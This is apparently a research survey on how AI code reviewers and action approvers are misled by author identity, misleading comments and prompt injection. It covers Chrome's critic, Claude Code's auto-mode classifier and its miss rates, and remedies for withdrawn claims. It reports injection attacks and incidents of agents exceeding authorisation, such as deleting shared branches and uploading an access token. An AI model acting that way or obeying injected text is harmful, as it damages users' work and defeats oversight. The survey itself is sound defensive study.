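An author's name or employer can sway a review even when nobody has tried to mislead anyone. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the details about the author. Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. On papers that the conference had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave a higher rating under the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and under the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. The rest were ties. All nine models leaned the same way, and one review remarked, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." (CMU is Carnegie Mellon University.)

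Identical ratings can hide a preference. A model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it gives one, so the researchers also calculated an average:

soft rating = Σ *r* × P(*r*), for each rating *r* from 1 to 10

Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same whole-number rating for the highly ranked and the lower-ranked university in 94.2% of comparisons. But its soft rating was higher for the highly ranked university in 68.6% and for the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. The soft-rating comparison counts differences as small as a hundredth of a point, so it shows a consistent lean but not a large one.

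The effect on decisions was modest. QwQ-32B moved 21.4% of previously rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they came from a highly ranked university, compared with 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one. It moved 3.2% of previously accepted papers below the threshold when they came from the highly ranked university and 7.9% when they came from the lower-ranked one. The models also favoured senior researchers over undergraduates and authors with 100 major publications over authors with none. Gender had smaller effects, which varied in direction. Most of the nine models were small, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current models.

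Shahriar and colleagues found something similar in code review. They told models that the same code came from either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Most models judged the engineer's code more leniently, although some did the opposite. On average, the author's status affected verdicts less than the wording of the task did, for example whether the model had to verify that code met security standards or identify threats.

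A reviewer loses little by not knowing who the author is, because a flaw is present whoever wrote the change. The operator can still use the author's identity to decide which changes get an automated review. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that projects could stop using automated security reviews for changes from untrusted contributors, since an approval might create false confidence. Ordinary software can apply such a rule before the review starts, without revealing the contributor's identity to the reviewing model.

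Some cues cannot be hidden, since a judge that compares two pieces of code has to read one of them first. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked models to choose the better of two candidates, one of which was known to be good. They left the code unchanged and altered one feature of the prompt at a time, such as the order of the candidates, a visible model name, an appeal to authority or a label calling one candidate a refined version. Several of these cues raised accuracy when they favoured the better candidate and lowered it, sometimes drastically, when they favoured the other. Distracting material caused the largest change for a GPT-based judge, cutting its accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.46% to 62.51%.

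Blinding addresses bias from model names and labels. To check for bias from the order of the candidates, Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with the order reversed. If the verdict changes, the judge was responding at least partly to position or to chance, and the harness can use a more direct check, such as running the code.

### Evidence that comments make no difference

Liu and Gao, however, cite a benchmark by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models. Similarly, the 6.9-point drop in Opus 4.5's detection rate under firm reassurance was not statistically significant. Thornton's result also supports the view that stronger models rely less on what an author tells them.

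However, the benchmark had only 100 samples, so it could have missed a drop of several points. *ALIBI* (2026), by contrast, describes false safety claims in comments that caused detectors to miss vulnerabilities. In the experiment with fixed prompts, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 found about as many of the real flaws with firm reassurance as without it, yet the review tools that approved 32 of 33 harmful changes ran on these same models. A model's resistance to one standard sentence is weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker, who can choose other words.

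### What a blinded reviewer can't know

Suppose a company asks for customer records to be deleted after 90 days, and the developer's code deletes them after 30. The code runs, has no security flaw and looks deliberate. A reviewer who sees only the code can't recognise the mistake, because the code is wrong only in relation to the request. The same is true of a calculation that uses last year's tax rate, or a working feature that the customer didn't order.

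A description also gives the reviewer something to compare with the code, so a false one can expose an attacker. In tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code approved one vulnerable change when the description only listed the changed files. It rejected the same change when it was described as adding a protection, because it noticed that the code removed that protection. This was a single case, but it shows that blinding can hide useful evidence. Sound assurances can help too, as Liu and Gao found when they removed them.

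Much of this loss is avoidable, because a reviewer can see the request without seeing the author's defence of the work. The reviewer of the deletion code needs to know that the company asked for 90 days, but does not need the developer's argument that the code is correct. If the person who wanted the change wrote the request before the work began, the harness can show the reviewer that request and withhold the argument. The validator in AgentSys already works this way.

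This solution works only if someone other than the author wrote the request. In an open-source project, a stranger may report a problem and also submit the fix, so an attacker can write both the request and the argument for the change. The reviewer can then treat the stated purpose only as a claim to check against the code.

### Judging first and reading the explanation second

In sequential unmasking, the reviewer examines the code, records a verdict with reasons, and then reads the author's account. This lets the reviewer use the account without it shaping their first judgement. Studies of people give some support for this order. Liu and Gao cite work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people rely less on an AI system's mistaken advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it.

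Liu and Gao tried the same approach on a model, deepseek-chat. The model first audited a function without notes, then received the static analyser's notes and a warning that the tool was sometimes wrong. They prompted it to quote the code behind each relevant note, and to keep its first verdict unless a note it had confirmed gave a concrete reason to change it.

With all the true notes, judging first made accuracy five points higher than showing the model the notes from the start. No other method in the study made true notes measurably useful. With false assurances, judging first raised detection by about five points, which could be chance. Checking each claim in a separate step raised it by 13 points, and using both methods together raised it by only six. These figures come from one model and from the functions that Liu and Gao used for development. Their final test did not include the judge-first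 method.

*ALIBI* reports that removing the comments beforehand gave the best protection, and that having a detector judge the code alone first also helped where the detector's design allowed it.

The weak result against false assurances makes sense because, in the second stage, the same model still reads a persuasive claim and decides whether to believe it. The model can abandon its first verdict even when that verdict is on record. In forensic work, other people can inspect the original reading and ask why it changed, but Liu and Gao's test counted only the model's final answer.

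A harness could store the reviewer's first verdict outside the model's context and compare it with the second. If the reviewer changes its verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe" after reading the description, it would have to name the lines of code that justify the change, and a separate model that hasn't seen the description could inspect those lines. If only the author's description supports the change, the harness would refer it to a person. For the deletion code, the reviewer would instead add an objection in the second stage, because it wouldn't have known about the 90-day rule before.

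None of the studies has tested this arrangement, and the extra work it would create depends on how often the first stage raises a false alarm. With the neutral prompt, Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of the repaired files. If a model like that reviewed every change, most honest developers would have to explain why a warning was wrong, and the people handling the disputed cases could soon start approving them without reading them.

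## How do products hide untrusted text from the model that approves actions?

An approver has to stop a harmful payment or deletion before it happens, whereas a reviewer can reject bad code after it is written. Google and Anthropic now give the approver's job to a second model and withhold most of what the agent has read. Google announced its version for the Chrome browser in December 2025, and Anthropic released one for Claude Code, its coding agent, in March 2026. Unlike CaMeL, both products let the model that plans the work read untrusted text, so a hostile page can still hijack the agent, and the approver has to catch the harmful action that follows.

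### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's agent carries out tasks on websites, such as finding a T-shirt and adding it to a shopping cart. The agent's planning model reads web pages to choose the next action, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

Google's User Alignment Critic is a separate Gemini model that checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no "unfiltered" web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. Suppose the planner is shopping for a T-shirt, and text in a product review leads it to propose opening the user's email. The critic doesn't see the review, and it can veto the action because opening the email doesn't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and makes a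 new plan. If its plans keep failing, it can return control to the user.

Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. An action often includes a value taken from a page, such as a web address, and the word "unfiltered" doesn't rule out some page content reaching the critic. Metadata may also reveal little about what a click will do, a problem Foerster and colleagues encountered with CaMeL's policies. Like CaMeL, the critic doesn't protect against false claims on a page, such as an invented discount.

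Besides the critic, Chrome has a second check, also shielded from web content, that limits which sites the agent may use for a task. The first release had a simpler version of this check than the full design. Chrome asks the user before the agent signs in with a saved password or opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. The agent should also stop before it buys something or sends a message. A separate classifier checks every page the agent visits for injections.

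Google has published little about how well the critic works. Parker describes automated attacks that Google runs against the whole system but gives no success rates. Eight months later, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes the critic as reading only metadata and also gives no figures. There seems to be no independent test either, so outsiders can't tell how often the critic misses harmful actions or blocks harmless ones.

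### What Claude Code's classifier receives

Much more evidence exists for Claude Code. In its original mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. People who got tired of clicking could turn the requests off, which left them with no check. In auto mode, a model called the classifier decides instead.

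Ordinary software lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without going through the classifier. The user can inspect and undo those edits later. Shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier. The harness passes the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the tool results.

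Removing tool results keeps hostile text away from the classifier. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to. The classifier can block this without reading the file, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

Removing the agent's prose stops it from arguing for its actions. In Anthropic's examples, an agent might claim that the user implicitly approved an action earlier, or that the agent definitely owns the thing it is about to delete. An agent can produce such arguments without any attacker. In one internal incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. Anthropic calls actions like these overeager because the agent pursues the user's goal but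 exceeds what the user authorised. It tuned the classifier mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less input. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested. A model that approves actions therefore needs the user's request as much as a reviewer of finished code does. Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison.

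When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's task looks like a request from the user, as with the CaMeL agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the task before the second agent starts, while the record still shows that an agent chose it. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, in case something the agent read has hijacked it. Claude Code attaches a warning to the agent's report if it is suspicious.

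### How often the classifier was wrong at launch

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons through only the actions that the first would block. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
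|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 52 cases (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). Those cases came only from incidents that somebody had noticed, either when an employee refused the action or in a later review.

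In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Hiding untrusted text can't prevent this kind of error, because the classifier is misreading the user's own words. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to Anthropic's later documentation, users who want to clear a block have to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

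Even a false positive rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 calls, the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Each mistake does limited damage, because the agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

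### Are people better at approving actions?

Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who checks every command carefully. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with people who may be less careful.

Anthropic paid for the study and hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. The classifier then judged the same commands:

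| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone. The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

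The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command deleted something, so developers protecting their own work might do better than 13.6%. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier would each have blocked.

Usage data weakly suggest that real users are careless too. By August they were approving 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. But most permission requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of them.

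Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

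Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that it allowed 11% of dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### The commissioned prompt-injection test

Those claims rest largely on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times against each model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer turned on, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

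The test reveals little about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every attack without it. With auto mode off, attacks on them succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and hadn't adapted them to the models in the test. Repeating a scenario ten times gives less information than trying ten different ones, so zero successes in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4% across new scenarios of the same kind.

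The comparison with OpenAI has further limits. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in either company's own browser extension. By the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer.

An outside researcher has since reported a successful attack on auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic responded that auto mode is a best-effort convenience and that the real boundary comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network access.

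### Independent tests

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026, a few weeks after auto mode was released. They wrote 128 requests about running servers and releasing software in which the user's aim was clear, but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk wasn't. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

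Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. But among the 160 actions it did review, it also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they measured a different workload. They deliberately wrote requests that left the user's consent unclear, which is where Anthropic had found most of the classifier's errors.

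*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared auto mode with other approval systems on 682 coding tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request carelessly would cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval step. However, auto mode also lowered the share of tasks completed without harm, from 57.4% to 44.0%.

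Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code with another company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they tested Anthropic's design more than its product. The agent without approval also seems to have run in a different harness, which could account for some of the difference.

### What the approver can't know

Removing tool results also removes information the classifier could use. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection. CaMeL would label the ID with its source.

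The same problem can block legitimate work. A command to delete a folder may refer to it by a variable, a short name that stands for the folder's location. If the classifier's input doesn't show what the variable stands for, the classifier can't determine what the command would delete. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode blocks such commands until the user names the exact location or the agent writes it out in full.

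Each review also adds a model call before the action can run, and the call includes part of the transcript. Anthropic stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for these calls in August, but they still count towards usage on some other plans. The delay mostly affects shell commands and web requests, because file reads and edits inside the project skip the review.

### Letting in facts that the harness has checked

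An approver can ignore the agent's claims and still receive facts from a source that the agent doesn't control. Anthropic has added checks of this kind to auto mode since its launch. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs `git status`, which lists changes that aren't yet in the project's saved history. It then tells the classifier whether there are any, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's assurance that nothing will be lost. According to Anthropic, the system also checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted repository (a store for a project's files and their history). This matters because sending a file to a public repository may leak it, even if sending it to a private one would be routine.

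When Claude Code runs the review itself, the classifier doesn't see tool results, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the agent looks up whether a repository is public, for example, the answer doesn't reach the classifier. The user can state the same fact in a message, and a user or administrator can list trusted repositories in Claude Code's settings. The classifier ignores such lists in the project's own settings files, because whoever supplied the project could have written them. It does read CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that the agent loads, so users need to know who can edit that file. It also reads notes that the operator's software adds to a tool result, and treats them as coming from the application.

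The best evidence for these additions in auto mode comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that worked with Anthropic. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including repository visibility, the state of the project's files and new rules about sensitive data. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic added the facts and the rules together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

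Wu and colleagues tested the value of checked facts more directly with Caper, a system that runs a command in an isolated copy of the workspace before anyone approves it. Ordinary software records what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to use the network. An approving model then reads a short report of these effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason for the refusal.

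The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each one a safe twin, with the same request and command but different effects. An approver that reads only the request and the command has no way to tell the two apart. They then varied what the approving model received:

| Approver receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
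| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More conversation reduced harm but also made the approver block more of the safe twins. Having a model predict the effects reduced harm further without reducing the false blocks. Only showing the approver the observed effects reduced both harm and false blocks. When it saw those effects, the approver did slightly better without the conversation, though the difference is only about seven tasks from a single run. The user's request would matter more when the same effect is acceptable to one user and harmful to another.

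When Caper replaced Claude Code's standard classifier, with the same models, the share of tasks harmed fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the 682 coding tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the 102 dangerous ones. Giving the approver the observed effects raised its cost from $0.017 to $0.019 per task, and it took about as long to decide.

Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the paired tasks, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who had adapted to the system. When a weaker approving model used the reports, it blocked far fewer safe twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Caper's standard version also gives the approver the conversation and some tool output, and its reports can quote changed files, so it isn't blind in Anthropic's sense.

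Caper also has to switch off network access during the trial run, because it can't take back anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it can't test payments or emails. For those, the harness can only give the approver facts it can look up beforehand, such as whether the recipient is already in the user's contacts.

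## Does telling a model to ignore something work as well as deleting it?

When Chrome's critic or Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives feedback and tries something else, but the text that misled it is still in its context. The harness could either delete that text or tell the agent to ignore it. An instruction is easier because nobody has to decide what to cut. It is also the obvious choice for a user who realises mid-conversation that they gave the assistant a wrong fact.

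### A wrong answer, pressed and then withdrawn

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether models recover when a user takes back a false claim. The study used seven open models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models answered 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects.

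For each question, a program picked one wrong answer at random before any model saw it. A simulated user pressed for that answer in three steps, saying first that it might be right, then that they were pretty sure, and finally that it was definitely correct. The model replied after each step. The user then backed down twice, the second time firmly asking the model to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge. For comparison, the same model answered the same question with no earlier conversation.

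The study reads off the probability that the model gives to each answer letter and calculates

gap = P(pressed answer | after the withdrawal) − P(pressed answer | clean context)

The subtraction matters because some wrong answers are tempting anyway. A gap of zero means that the pressure has left no trace on that answer. The table shows average probabilities for three of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

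| Model and benchmark | Clean context | Under pressure | After the withdrawal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 0.076 | 0.933 | 0.113 | 0.037 |

For Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro, the gap is 0.750 − 0.091 = 0.659. After the user pressed a wrong answer and then withdrew it, the model got wrong 80.4% of the questions it had answered correctly in a clean context. Qwen2.5-14B faced just as much pressure on TruthfulQA but recovered almost completely. On the same benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B was afterward slightly less likely to give the pressed answer than in a clean context.

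The average gap across all 14 combinations was 0.303. All seven models had a larger gap on MMLU-Pro than on TruthfulQA, perhaps because they knew fewer of the MMLU-Pro answers and so could rely less on their own knowledge.

Shnaidman also checked whether the models were reacting just to the length of the conversation, or to seeing the wrong answer at all. A neutral conversation of the same length left an average gap of −0.007, and a single neutral mention of the wrong answer left a gap of 0.165. When the earlier text quoted the claim from a previous user, with a note that it wasn't evidence, the gap was only 0.046.

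That last result suggests that labelling a claim as unreliable when it arrives works better than withdrawing it later. But the comparison is uneven, because the labelled claim appeared once, while the user pressed the other claim three times before withdrawing it. The model also replied to each of those three messages, often adopting the wrong answer, so the study can't separate the user's influence from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own replies.

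### Eight remedies compared

Shnaidman tried several ways of undoing the pressure, and counted a remedy as restoring a model on a benchmark only if the average gap was no more than 0.025 in either direction, accuracy was at most one percentage point below the clean level, and three measures of confidence were close to their clean levels.

| Remedy | What happens to the conversation | Combinations restored (of 14) |
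|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the claim | Kept | 2 |
| User says the claim was wrong | Kept | 2 |
| System message says to ignore unsupported claims | Kept | 2 |
| Model told to verify its answer first | Kept | 3 |
| Neutral summary | Replaced | 11 |
| Rebuilt factual state | Replaced | 12 |
| Only the final request to ignore the claim remains | Removed | 14 |
| Complete deletion | Removed | 14 |

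The standard is strict enough that Qwen2.5-14B fails with a gap of 0.037. But allowing a gap of up to 0.05 raised the count for the ordinary request only from two to three.

The complete deletion row adds little information, because deletion leaves exactly the same prompt as the clean context and so had to score the same 14. The self-verification result probably understates what checking can do, because the prompt told the model to verify its answer internally and return only a letter, which left it no room to work through the question. A model that reasons at length before answering might do better.

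The summary was also the same for every question. It contained a statement that some answer options had been discussed and that no user claim should count as verified. The rebuilt state contained the question, its options and a note that the user's earlier claims were excluded. Neither text identified the answer the user had pushed for, so the few failures probably came from the change in wording. The results don't show how well compaction would work, because in compaction a model writes the summary from the contaminated conversation and could carry the false claim into it.

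A further test removed the pressure a little at a time. It used five combinations with large gaps and kept the final request to ignore the claim in every version:

| What remained of the pressure | Average gap |
|---|---|
| All three messages | 0.462 |
| The two milder messages | 0.408 |
| Only "it might be" | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

One tentative suggestion, which the user later withdrew, alone left more than half of the original gap, so deleting only the most forceful message would have done little to close it.

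A smaller experiment in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) found a similar effect in one of three models. The researchers asked small open models a final question after the full earlier conversation, after a neutral exchange, or with no prior conversation. One model answered 16 of 46 questions correctly after the full conversation, 42 after the neutral exchange and 41 with no prior conversation. The other two each got two fewer right after the full conversation than with no prior conversation, a difference that could easily be chance.

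### Keeping the conversation and adding the right answer

Shnaidman kept the whole conversation and added a block of text, labelled as trusted evidence, that supported the correct answer. Average accuracy rose from 0.368 with the ordinary request to 0.929, and the share of questions on which the model chose the answer it was being pressed to give fell from 41.2% to 4.3%.

This is an upper bound, because a program wrote the evidence from the benchmark's own reference answers. On MMLU-Pro, the models averaged about 37% in a clean context and 90% with the evidence, so the evidence did more than help them recover from the pressure. It also gave them answers they didn't know. A real assistant would have to find the evidence itself, and what it found might be incomplete, irrelevant or wrong.

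The result is still useful where a reliable source exists. If a user gives a supplier's old bank details and then withdraws them, the harness can look up the current details in the company's register and give them to the model. The harness has to do the lookup outside the model and control which text is labelled as trusted evidence, because a hostile web page can include the same label.

### Why a correction leaves the original in place

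A language model stores an internal representation of each token it reads and uses these representations when it processes later tokens. A correction adds new representations without changing the old ones. The model could learn to disregard the old ones, so this alone doesn't prove that a withdrawn claim will keep influencing it.

Ding (2026) looked for that influence in 24 open models with up to 70 billion parameters in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*. The main experiment used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Readers first think the man hunted the deer, then have to change their minds at "ran". After such a sentence, the models were more likely to give the next sentence the structure they had just had to abandon. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the first reading was correct.

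Ding then replaced the stored representations of "the deer" with ones from a different sentence. This removed almost all the effect in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which is good evidence that those models were still using what they had computed before the correction.

A related test used plain statements that a later sentence corrected. The old value still influenced predictions in eight of nine models. In most of them, the influence came through the text after the statement, which suggests that the old value had already spread. The shifts in probability were small and don't mean that the models would give the old value if asked directly.

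Information can also spread through the visible conversation, so deleting the original message may not remove it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a user who mentions their location in the first message and later asks the assistant to forget it. The fourth message draws on the first, and the eighth draws on the fourth. Deleting the first message leaves the location in the other two, even if the model never saw the first message while writing the eighth. To be safe, the system must also delete every message the model wrote with the unwanted one in its context, and anything built on those in turn.

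### What newer models do

The models in Shnaidman's study date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. The user also openly pushed the wrong answer, whereas a hostile web page may state a falsehood once, in passing. Early trials with open-ended answers showed weaker effects that varied more between models. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of remedies on leading commercial models, but several studies have tested parts of the problem on them.

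In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that come from the model rather than the user. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. The models often guessed at missing details, produced a full answer too early and then kept relying on it as further details arrived.

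For two of the models, the researchers also had the user repeat all the details in a final message. This makes it possible to compare the same information with and without the earlier conversation:

| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Details spread over the conversation | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Same, then all details repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All details together in a new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |

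Repeating everything recovered roughly half of the loss. The rest of the loss came from keeping the earlier conversation in the context, even though the user had made no false claims in it. The final message didn't ask the model to disregard its earlier attempts, so the test doesn't show how much more that would have helped.

Newer models still have this weakness. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a team led by Laban repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks.

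Users also change their minds, which is closer to withdrawing a claim. For *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user adds details, revises earlier ones and switches to a related task, twice each. Every conversation ends with a request that has a known correct answer. GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of 200 maths problems when given the final request directly and 80.5% when it came after the six changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98.0% to 82.0%. On 50 programming tasks the losses were smaller, from 86% to 80% for GPT-5.5 and from 86% to 84% for Gemini, and could be due to chance.

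These conversations mix revisions with other changes, so the headline figures don't isolate the effect of an outdated detail. But when Tack and colleagues varied the number of each kind of change separately, accuracy on the maths problems fell as that number rose.

The most recent models can also repeat material that a user has withdrawn. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on drafting messages and reports for someone else to read. The user asked the model to include an item and later told it to leave the item out. About half of the replies mentioned the edit, and another model that saw only the reply could identify the withdrawn item in about 13% of cases. In one real conversation, an assistant removed a password from some code and then quoted it in a comment explaining the removal.

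Part of this effect comes from naming the item at all, even to rule it out. In one comparison, 35.6% of replies mentioned the exclusion when the user had ruled the item out from the start, and 64.6% did when the user had asked for it and then withdrawn it. Telling the model that its entire reply would go to the recipient still left such remarks in 36.4% of replies. Deleting the sentences that mentioned the edit worked far better, cutting the number of replies that gave away the item from 303 to 24 in one set of 1,239. The study measures disclosure, so it doesn't show that the withdrawn items distorted the rest of the reply.

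None of these experiments tested whether a request to ignore earlier text cancels an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. An attacker can also write the page to resist such requests, which an honest user who later changes their mind wouldn't do.

### Finding the turn at fault

Deleting a whole conversation also deletes everything useful in it. If the harness could identify the turn that went wrong, it could remove only that turn. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a system designed to do this for misunderstandings between a user and an assistant.

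Loci treats the conversation as a list of requirements that the assistant has recorded. Suppose a user booking a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", along with "under £200" and "no stops". The assistant proposes the only flight that meets all three requirements, and the user rejects it. The assistant can tell from the rejection that something is wrong, but not what.

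Three other flights are available. Two leave in the evening and meet the requirements on price and stops. The third leaves in the afternoon without stops but costs £250. Loci gives each recorded requirement *i* a score:

score(*i*) = Σ *b*(*x*), for every option *x* that requirement *i* rules out

where *b*(*x*) is the estimated probability that the user wants option *x*. If the three flights are equally likely, the departure time scores 2/3 because it rules out two of them. The price scores 1/3 and the number of stops scores zero. Loci keeps a requirement with a low score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and drops one with a high score without asking.

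Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on Twenty Questions, in which the assistant has to guess what the user is thinking of. When they corrupted half of the assistant's interpretations, the interpretation Loci ranked as most suspicious was wrong in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best simpler method. Deleting it would therefore have removed a correct interpretation in about a quarter of failed games.

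That can add many exchanges. In a version of the game with 200 species of bird, dropping suspects without asking took an average of 217 further exchanges to reach the right answer, while always checking first took 22. The best policy chose between asking and dropping according to the score. In free conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, it took 8.1 further exchanges on average, compared with 20.2 for checking the latest interpretations first and 41.8 for starting again.

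The researchers also asked Llama to identify which of its own interpretations were wrong. With the same checking procedure, Loci needed 41% fewer exchanges than Llama's own ranking. The researchers suggest that the misunderstanding that spoiled the conversation may also have spoiled Llama's diagnosis. Harness designers should therefore be cautious about letting a contaminated model choose what to delete, though this result comes from one small model.

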